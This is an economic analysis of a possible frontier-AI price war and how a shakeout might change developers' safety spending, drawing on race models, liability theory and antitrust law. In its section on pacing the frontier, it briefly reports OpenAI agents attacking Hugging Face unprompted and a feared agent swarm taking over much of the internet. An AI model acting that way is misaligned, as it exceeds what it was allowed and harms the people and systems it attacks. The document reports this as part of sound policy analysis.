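Unlike buyers of memory chips, AI customers still pay far more for some suppliers' products than for others. In late May 2026, Anthropic accounted for about 11% of the tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) but about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. It therefore earned about six times as much per token as the other developers on average. Matsuoka, who gives these figures, adds that Anthropic charged around $25 to $30 per million tokens of output for its Opus models, while a cheap DeepSeek model cost less than 20 cents.

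The market for routine work looks more like the DRAM market. Models priced below $1 per million input tokens received 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January and 41% by June. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models offer about 90% of a flagship's capability for a sixth of the cost. Developers of flagship models therefore depend on customers having enough work that needs the last 10% of capability.

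Estimates of how hard it is to switch suppliers differ widely. Matsuoka thinks a customer can do it in days by changing a routing table, the list of which model gets which request. Google already sells an agent that chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that customers have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that a better rival model wouldn't displace it. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last.

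Customers seem to care about the quality of AI models and to be fairly free to switch between them. Forlini reports that the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, was at least partly to blame for the company's flat revenue in the autumn, while a new Google model gained users. Quality wouldn't have mattered much if customers had thought of models as interchangeable, and a disappointing release wouldn't have hurt OpenAI so soon if they had been locked in.

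### Costs that developers can't take back

Matsuoka estimates that training a frontier model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and could cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. The cost of bringing an open-weight model up to the level of the previous frontier is about $40 million now and could fall to $5 million. A frontier developer has to pay for training before it can sell the model, and then has perhaps a year before rivals offer something as good. A fab can make saleable chips for much longer than a year.

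AI developers' contracts for computing capacity last longer than their models. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the timetable: $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion in total before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, about $68 billion a year, the next year's commitments alone would use up all of it.

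OpenAI's commitments may be even larger. Matsuoka lists about $300 billion with Oracle, $90 billion with the chipmaker AMD and $38 billion with Amazon, but warns that the widely quoted total of $1.15 trillion mixes contracts with looser announcements and letters of intent.

A developer with such contracts is in much the same position as a memory maker with a new fab. In a slump, it too would have reason to keep selling below full cost. The lead times are also similar. In mid-2026, companies were making final investment decisions on data centres due in 2028 and 2029, before anyone could know what demand would be in those years.

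So far the AI industry has had too little capacity, as the DRAM industry did in 1995, before the glut. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting an AI chip by the hour had risen by about 30% in 2026. The price of using a model fell in the same year, partly because developers were getting more work out of each chip.

### Matsuoka's five scenarios

Satoshi Matsuoka, who works on supercomputers at Japan's RIKEN research institute, set out in July 2026 to calculate when this build-out would fail to pay for itself. A chip reads a model's active parameters from memory for every token it generates, so Matsuoka measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data read. A company that buys new chips at 2026 prices pays about 17 cents per petabyte, with the purchase price spread over four years. A company whose older chips have already paid for themselves pays about 5 cents for power and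 upkeep.

At any price between 5 and 17 cents, a company with old, paid-off chips makes a profit while a newcomer loses money. The gap between their costs narrows to about twofold in 2027, then widens again to threefold or more as owners pay off each new generation of chips. Memory makers with paid-off fabs had the same advantage over newcomers.

Announced plans would multiply capacity by about 2.6 by 2029. Matsuoka also assumes that software improvements will cut the data read per token by 30% a year, which would increase supply without new buildings, as smaller circuits did in DRAM. Token sales would then have to double every year for four years for the new capacity to pay for itself. If sales grew by only 50% a year, more than half of the capacity would stand idle by 2029. Efficiency gains of 15% a year would lower the required growth in sales to 1.6 times a year, and gains of 45% would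 raise it to 2.4 times.

Published counts of tokens were growing four- to sevenfold a year in mid-2026, well above the threshold. Matsuoka lowers this estimate to two- or threefold, because the counts include AI summaries that nobody asked for, repeated reading of the same text by AI agents, and usage that Chinese developers sell below cost. At that rate, growth could slow little or not at all before falling below the threshold.

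| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Owners of older, paid-off chips set prices, and developers rent from them |
| Commoditization crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly, or top prices fall along with cheap ones; a major developer refinances or merges |
| Jevons absorption | 20% | Cheaper AI attracts so much extra use that all the new capacity pays |
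| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | Models become commodities, but developers still earn premium prices on services built around them |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Export controls split the market between Western and Chinese models |

The crash is the scenario closest to DRAM's history, and in most versions it arrives in 2028 or later. The probabilities are Matsuoka's own judgments, not outputs of the model. The crash's probability started at 15%, rose to 30% and settled at 25% over five rounds of revision. Matsuoka also discloses using Anthropic's Claude to help build the model and OpenAI's ChatGPT to review the drafts, although the report assesses both companies' prospects.

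Matsuoka names several warning signs that outsiders can check, including a price cut of more than 30% on a flagship closed model. The September cuts were bigger than that, but they applied to models a step below the flagships, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Kharazian says developers are also cutting prices on their most expensive models. The main sign of a crash is token sales growing while revenue from them stalls. OpenAI's flat revenue might be the start of that, or the company might be losing customers to Anthropic and Google.

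Mills reports evidence from Citadel Securities in September that lower prices were increasing usage by enough to raise total spending on AI. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Higher spending makes a shakeout less likely in the near term, but memory makers still went through price wars during decades of growing demand.

### What a failed developer would leave behind

A chip that runs one company's model can run another's, so a rival could take over a failed developer's computing capacity quickly. xAI has already leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 200,000 AI chips, to its rival Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Cloud companies own most of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and they would look for new customers if either developer failed.

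The models are harder to compare with anything in the memory business. A failed developer's closed model could disappear, or the creditors could sell it. An open-weight model would stay on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it, and any cloud company could keep selling access to it. A memory fab often survived its owner's bankruptcy too, but it needed a buyer and new equipment.

A freely available model would stop improving once its developer abandoned it. If benchmark leads fade as fast as PitchBook estimates, the abandoned model would stop holding down the price of the best models within about a year, but it would keep routine work cheap for much longer. The survivors of an AI shakeout could therefore raise prices only on work that needs a recent model, and only if other developers also stopped giving recent models away. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron faced no competition from free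 products after 2013.

### Who could outlast a price war

OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the money would last just under three years. Forlini also reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit in September, and then raised $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. But it depended on two customers for about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Google, a competitor, is one of its main suppliers of computing power.

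Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. In June, Google was planning to raise another $80 billion for its build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta owns about a tenth. In October it released a frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later gave away the weights of another. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either model. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and it also receives rent from Anthropic.

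Developers inside large companies can lose money for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but their owners can close them without going bankrupt, as Intel did with its DRAM business. Google needs AI to defend its search business and sells computing power to other developers, so it seems the least likely to leave the market. Meta and SpaceX could more easily decide that renting out their chips pays better than developing AI models.

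Few developers have left the market so far, and bigger companies hired staff and licensed technology from most of those that did. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Google rehired Character.AI's founders. All three companies paid to license the smaller firm's technology. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. In July, Matsuoka described Meta and xAI as "former AI labs" because they had begun to rent out computing power, but both released new models within about three months.

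Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta had the most computing power of any frontier AI developers at the end of 2025. All five released new models between September and November 2026, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December. So frontier AI may be in a price war, but developers haven't started leaving the market yet.

The companies that build data centres are under more strain. In October, yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to developers, rose above 15%, and the Australian firm Firmus cancelled its listing. Patience doesn't think CoreWeave is in trouble, because its largest customers are rich technology companies. But if lenders became more cautious, developers that rent computing power would have to pay more for it or wait longer.

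### State support for AI developers

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't, so lenders would charge less and lend more. Critics saw moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Friar soon said OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but said it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the US. In October, OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

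David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the US had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That argument would weaken as a shakeout reduced the number of developers. If only two were left, a government might well decide that it couldn't let either fail, as South Korean creditors decided about Hynix.

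In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, a struggling chipmaker, in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat but could buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its chip-making business. A similar condition on an AI developer would discourage it from leaving the market, which could prolong a price war.

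Governments can also support developers by buying from them. Matsuoka expects national laboratories and other publicly funded research to keep using AI in a slump, because their budgets don't depend on quarterly results. But governments can interrupt sales as well. In June 2026, US export controls restricted Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 for 18 days.

Chinese support is more direct. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and that March the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Zhipu (now Z.ai) through companies they own. Matsuoka thinks state money would let Chinese developers keep prices low for a decade, while Western ones would have to retreat as soon as investors lost confidence. This probably overstates how uniform the Chinese industry is, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Alibaba can fund its models from its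 other businesses. But a few developers with patient funders would be enough to keep new open-weight models coming, which would make it hard for the surviving American developers to raise prices even after most of their domestic rivals had gone.

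## The case that fewer developers would spend more on safety

Some people who study AI risk expect developers to be more careful if there are fewer of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) warns that too many teams could undercut each other on safety, and suggests encouraging groups to merge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed the same fear of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with and start helping a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first.

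Three more economic arguments support the same conclusion. Profitable survivors have a reputation to protect, a large firm bears more of the harm it causes, and a few firms can agree on restraint and monitor each other more easily than many can. These arguments apply mostly after the price war, when the survivors share the market.

### How the number of teams changes a race

Armstrong and colleagues imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

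After that, only the winner's safety level matters. At a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), which is a Nash equilibrium because no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is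 at least *en*.

In this version of the model, adding rivals makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful, even though a shortcut is no more useful for winning than it was with fewer rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to six and three teams with an enmity of 0.5. Dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but only a sixth of that gap when μ is 6.

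| Risk of disaster | Six teams, μ = 1 | Three teams, μ = 1 | Six teams, μ = 6 | Three teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams know only their own | 76% | 63% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Teams know everyone's | 72% | 53% | 22% | 12% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three teams are usually safer than six. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against five rivals than against two. But the risk of disaster is then below 1% with either three or six teams, and Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

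After a shakeout, three large developers that follow each other's every release may know more about their rivals than six secretive ones would. When μ is 6, going from six teams that know only their own capability to three that know everyone's raises the risk from 0.6% to 12%. Enmity could also rise, since companies that have spent years trying to bankrupt each other might well be on worse terms. If enmity doubles while the number of teams halves, the risk in the first row stays the same, because it depends on *e* × *n*.

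The model covers restraint but not safety budgets. It has no customers, prices or shortage of cash, and the teams race once for a single prize. A developer that comes second in today's market can still sell its AI, so losing may matter less than it does in the model.

Frontier AI also has few developers already. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes them as "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race". Going from five developers to three would reduce the risk in most versions of the model, but three developers can still race.

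### Profits that make a reputation worth keeping

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that repeat business can lead sellers to keep quality up even when buyers can't check it before paying and no court will enforce a promise. A seller that secretly cuts quality saves money once but loses its customers when they find out, so it keeps quality up only if the future profit from those customers is worth more than the saving.

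Suppose a seller can save $10 per unit by cutting quality, and buyers find out within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit margin of $1 per unit every year, starting next year, is worth $10 today. The seller therefore needs a lasting margin of at least $1 per unit to keep quality up. At a margin of $0.50, its future profits are worth only $5, so it does better by cutting quality.

Slow detection makes this much harder, because the seller collects the saving every year until buyers notice. If they take *T* years, the margin has to be at least 10 × (1.1^*T* − 1) per unit, which is 3.3 for three years and 6.1 for five.

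Customers would quickly notice if an AI model became worse at writing code, but they might take years to discover that it behaves badly in rare situations. A developer that skips a test for a one-in-a-thousand accident will usually face no consequences. Concern for reputation therefore does much more to keep models reliable in everyday use than to prevent rare disasters.

A price war weakens a seller's incentive to maintain quality because it cuts the margin, but how much depends on what the seller expects afterwards. If a seller earns nothing for five years and then 3 per unit every year, its future profits are worth 18.6 today. That is more than the 10 it could save by cutting quality, so it maintains quality. If it has only a 50% chance of surviving the price war, those profits are worth 9.3, so it cuts quality. A developer with a rich parent company might therefore maintain its safety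 spending through a price war that leads a weaker rival to cut back.

In Klein and Leffler's argument, even many competing firms can earn the necessary margin if buyers understand that a very low price probably means low quality. Anthropic, for example, charges far more per token than most developers do, although it has several strong rivals. A shakeout might raise margins, but developers can also earn them without one.

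The argument also works only for the kinds of safety that customers care about. A hospital wants a model that gets drug doses right, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that strangers can't use to plan a cyberattack.

Developers also have a reputation among job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It depends on rivals competing for the same people, so it could weaken as the number of rivals falls.

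The same reasoning applies to a firm's survival. Franchise value is the future profit that a firm would lose if it failed or a government shut it down. Suppose that skipping a test saves $100 million but adds one percentage point to the chance that an accident closes the company. A company with $200 billion of future profits at stake would lose $2 billion on average by skipping the test, so it runs it. If the company had only $5 billion at stake, it would skip the test, because the average loss of $50 million is less than the saving.

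A long price war could reduce the future profits that give a developer a reason to avoid disaster. The owners of a nearly bankrupt company have almost nothing left to lose, because shareholders aren't liable for its debts. Economists developed this argument mainly for banks, which also provide much of the evidence on it. The argument assumes that the company would close after a disaster. If a government rescued it instead, the owners might keep some of their future profits and so have less reason to prevent a disaster, a problem known as moral hazard.

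### How much of the harm a large firm bears

A large firm sometimes has a reason to be careful because it would bear much of the harm it causes. The economist Jan Brueckner applied this idea to airlines in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (2002). An extra flight at a busy hour delays all the others. An airline with half of the flights bears roughly half of that delay, so it has more reason to move the extra flight than an airline with a twentieth of them.

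AI developers also share some losses. An accident at one could scare customers away from all of them or lead governments to restrict the whole industry. Suppose such an accident costs the industry $6 billion in lost business, split evenly among developers of the same size, and nobody sues. The table shows what a test that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would be worth to a developer. It also shows how much of the total harm the developer bears if outsiders lose $10 billion or $1 trillion.

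| | One of six | One of three | The only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss | $1 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Value of the test to the developer | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Share of total harm, outsiders lose $10 billion | 6% | 13% | 38% |
| Share of total harm, outsiders lose $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Going from six developers to three doubles what each would pay for the test, and the extra money could fund many cheap precautions. But if outsiders lose $1 trillion, the test is worth about $10 billion to society, and even a monopolist would pay only $60 million for it. A real catastrophe would probably cost the industry more than $6 billion, but a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, however many people it harms. Market share therefore significantly affects spending to prevent accidents that mainly hurt the AI business,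 but has very little effect on spending to prevent catastrophes.

The threat of a lawsuit deters a large company more than a small one, because the large company can pay more of the damages. A developer with $2 billion can pay only a fifth of a $10 billion judgment, while one with $20 billion can pay all of it. A shakeout that left larger developers could therefore deter more risky behaviour, though only for damages up to what the surviving companies are worth. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules but doesn't think they are enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because a developer's incentives still don't match the public's.

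### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

A smaller group of developers should find it easier to agree on a slowdown and notice if somebody breaks the agreement, because there are fewer pairs of rivals who might distrust each other. Twenty developers form 190 pairs, six form 15, and three form only three. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do.

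In July 2026, staff at AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers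 used the time for safety research.

He proposed three steps, which developers and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
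2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify them.

Amodei's plan is an alternative way to get one of the benefits people hope for from a shakeout. He doesn't want developers to stop training models, and he doesn't argue for fewer developers. But the second step of his plan should be easier with fewer developers, because a common limit would need fewer signatures and fewer teams of evaluators.

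Altman said within a day that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). In November, Amodei outlined a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing in general.

### What competition law allows

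Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but that a few kinds of agreement are illegal whatever the reason for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since developers would be promising each other not to release products.

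A court may not accept safety as a justification even if it does weigh the benefits. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a developer's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

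The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models until somebody finds a fix. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself, higher if all of them sign contracts with a shared auditor, and highest if they make a formal agreement with each other. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

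Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

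Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals talk about safety. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a defence bill earlier in the year, but according to the lawsuit, Congress hadn't enacted one. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin reports that the only informal protection it gives to standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

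Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Memory-chip makers have fixed prices, and AI developers who meet to discuss safety could do the same.

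Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For a binding pause, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at the same danger threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would work as well with ten developers as with three.

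A small group of developers may not need a formal agreement to hold models back. Anthropic and OpenAI had both done so without one by August 2026, as Siegler notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). He also mentions less flattering explanations, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending. If the reason was safety, such restraint should be easier with two or three developers, since each can quickly see whether the others are following. But it can end as soon as one of them releases a better model.

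### When an agreement reduces the public benefit

Legally allowing developers to cooperate could even reduce safety spending. In *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017), the economists Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel modelled firms that invest in making their products more sustainable and then compete for customers who value this. The firms invested less when they could coordinate their investments, but more when they could instead coordinate prices or output, because each extra sale from a better product was then more profitable.

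Developers invest less in safety when they decide together, because part of the return comes from rivals' customers. Suppose a safety improvement costs a developer $5 million and brings in $8 million of profit before that cost, including $6 million from customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival. A developer deciding alone would make the improvement, but developers deciding together would gain only $2 million in profit to set against the $5 million cost, so they would agree not to make it.

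Developers may be more willing to delay a release if their rivals do the same. For example, a developer that delays alone might lose $5 million, $4 million of it to rivals, but only $1 million if they all delay together. An agreement could therefore produce more restraint while reducing the safety work that developers do to attract customers. Amodei's second step includes both common standards and limits on the rate of progress. The standards would be less likely to reduce safety spending if they set only a minimum and each developer decided separately how far to exceed it.

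## The case that a shakeout would cut safety spending

A shakeout could instead cut safety spending. While prices are falling, a developer postpones safety work because it brings in no cash. If the developer comes close to bankruptcy, its owners gain from risky bets because other people would bear most of the loss. The developers that spent least on safety may then be the most likely to survive, leaving their customers with fewer safer competitors to switch to.

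Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that AI companies already underinvest in safety and that competition can make such investment "a strategic liability". Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that critics think financial incentives will always favour speed. One of these critics, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely.

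These critics mostly blame competition, which a shakeout would eventually reduce. Anyone who concludes that a shakeout is bad for safety also has to believe that the price war does lasting damage, or that survivors with few rivals would spend even less on it.

### Why safety work is easy to postpone

Safety work costs money now and mostly prevents losses years later. Suppose a $50 million research project would save a developer $100 million on average in accident costs five years from now. At a discount rate of 10%, that saving is worth $62 million today, so the project is worth funding. But a developer losing money in a price war might have to promise investors 40% a year. At that rate the saving is worth only $19 million, so the developer drops the project.

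The benefit of safety spending is also hard to see, because nobody can point to an accident it prevented. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes interviews with 35 people who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Most said that reducing risks meant giving up something else, and that the abstract benefits were hard to justify against the tangible downsides. Twenty-two mentioned extra engineering costs, 12 said safeguards could make their agents perform worse, and 10 said the work competed with business priorities. The interviews covered makers of AI products in general, not frontier developers in a price war, but a shortage of cash would presumably make the same trade-offs harder.

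Research is probably the easiest kind of safety investment to cut, since its benefits come late and rivals share them. Evaluation is harder to drop if customers ask for the results, though a developer can still shorten it. Holding back its best model costs a developer more in a price war, because it then has to compete with an older one, mainly on price. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, expects market forces to push firms to release models even when they privately think serious harm is probable.

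### Gambling near bankruptcy

A developer that is short of cash may be unable to afford safety work. Heavy debt can also encourage what economists call gambling for resurrection, in which a company takes dangerous risks because its shareholders keep the gains if the risks pay off, while its creditors bear much of the loss if they don't.

Suppose a developer owes $1.2 billion. If it spends six months testing its new model, it will be worth $1.1 billion. If it releases the model now, it has a 50% chance of being worth $1.6 billion and a 50% chance of having an accident that leaves it worth $0.2 billion.

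| | Test first | Release now, no accident | Release now, accident | Release now, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Creditors receive | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Owners receive | $0 | $0.4 billion | $0 | $0.2 billion |

Releasing the model now lowers the company's average value by $200 million, but the owners gain $200 million because the creditors lose $400 million. Anyone the accident hurts also loses. If the company had no debts, the owners would choose to test, because they would bear the full $200 million loss.

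Industrial polluters seem to behave similarly. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) found that about 350 American firms exceeded their water-pollution limits 50% more as bankruptcy approached, then improved greatly after filing. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) found that oil and gas firms in financial distress polluted more intensively.

AI developers could face this temptation even without large bank loans. In a slump, Anthropic's computing commitments would work much like debt, because its suppliers would share the loss if it couldn't pay. Google differs because its other businesses are profitable and its shareholders would pay for a failed gamble themselves.

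The argument also assumes that managers do whatever benefits shareholders. Managers may refuse to gamble because a disaster would end their careers, or because they care about safety for its own sake. Creditors can also demand a say in risky decisions as a condition of lending. But they would do this to protect their money, so they might not object to a risk that falls only on outsiders.

### The judgment-proof problem

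A company can be far from bankruptcy and still too small to pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the company's incentive to take care. If a company worth $1 billion causes $100 billion of harm, a court can make it pay only $1 billion, so the company takes no more care than it would to avoid $1 billion of harm. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

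In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *H*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as low as possible. But a firm that cares only about its average profit and has assets *y* smaller than *H* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and its probability is $1.6 million divided by safety spending. Spending $40 million then leaves a 4% chance of an accident. The table shows how much firms of different sizes would spend on safety if they had to pay for any harm they caused, up to everything they own.

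| Value of the firm | Safety spending | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $20 million | 8% |
| $1 billion | $40 million | 4% |
| $25 billion | $200 million | 0.8% |
| $100 billion | $400 million | 0.4% |

The right amount of safety spending for society is $400 million. A firm worth $1 billion spends only $40 million, which makes an accident ten times as likely. If a price war cuts the firm's value to $250 million, it cuts its safety spending to $20 million, although an accident would do as much harm as before.

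Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less than proper care. Suppose that, in the same example, courts regard $400 million of safety spending as proper care. Any firm worth more than $25 billion would spend the full amount, because doing so would free it from liability. A firm worth less would still find it cheaper to be negligent. So if a price war pushed a firm's value from just above $25 billion to just below it, the firm would cut its safety spending by half.

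Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause also have little reason to buy insurance. For the company worth $1 billion, 99% of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to the victims. Insurers may not offer enough cover anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to cover lawsuits.

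Friedman thinks no AI company could pay for a true catastrophe. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September 2026 to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars. A company worth $2 trillion could in principle pay for damage on the scale of Katrina but not of the pandemic. However, most of that value is profit that investors expect in the future, which a price war could destroy. The accident itself could also destroy it, long before a court awarded any damages.

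Even a company that can pay may escape liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice when other firms have adapted and deployed the model.

The judgment-proof problem should be worst during the price war, especially for developers that are about to leave the market, and should ease afterwards if the survivors are larger.

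### Whether the least careful developers survive

A shakeout can reduce the share of the industry's research spending that goes to safety even if no developer changes its policy. If three developers spend 8% of their research budgets on safety and three equally large ones spend 4%, the average is 6%. If the three that spend 8% fail, the average drops to 4%.

Careful developers may be more likely to fail because safety work puts them at a disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a company that delays a model for extra testing and loses market share to a less cautious competitor.

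But safety budgets are probably too small to decide who survives. If a hypothetical $2 billion of the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026 went to safety, cutting that spending entirely would make the company's money last only about seven weeks longer. Restraint, such as delaying a model, could matter more. If a delay cost OpenAI a tenth of its sales for a year, it would lose $4 billion in revenue at its third-quarter pace.

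If patient funders decide who survives, as they mostly did in memory chips, the shakeout needn't favour either careful or careless developers. xAI, for example, which got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, has SpaceX's money behind it.

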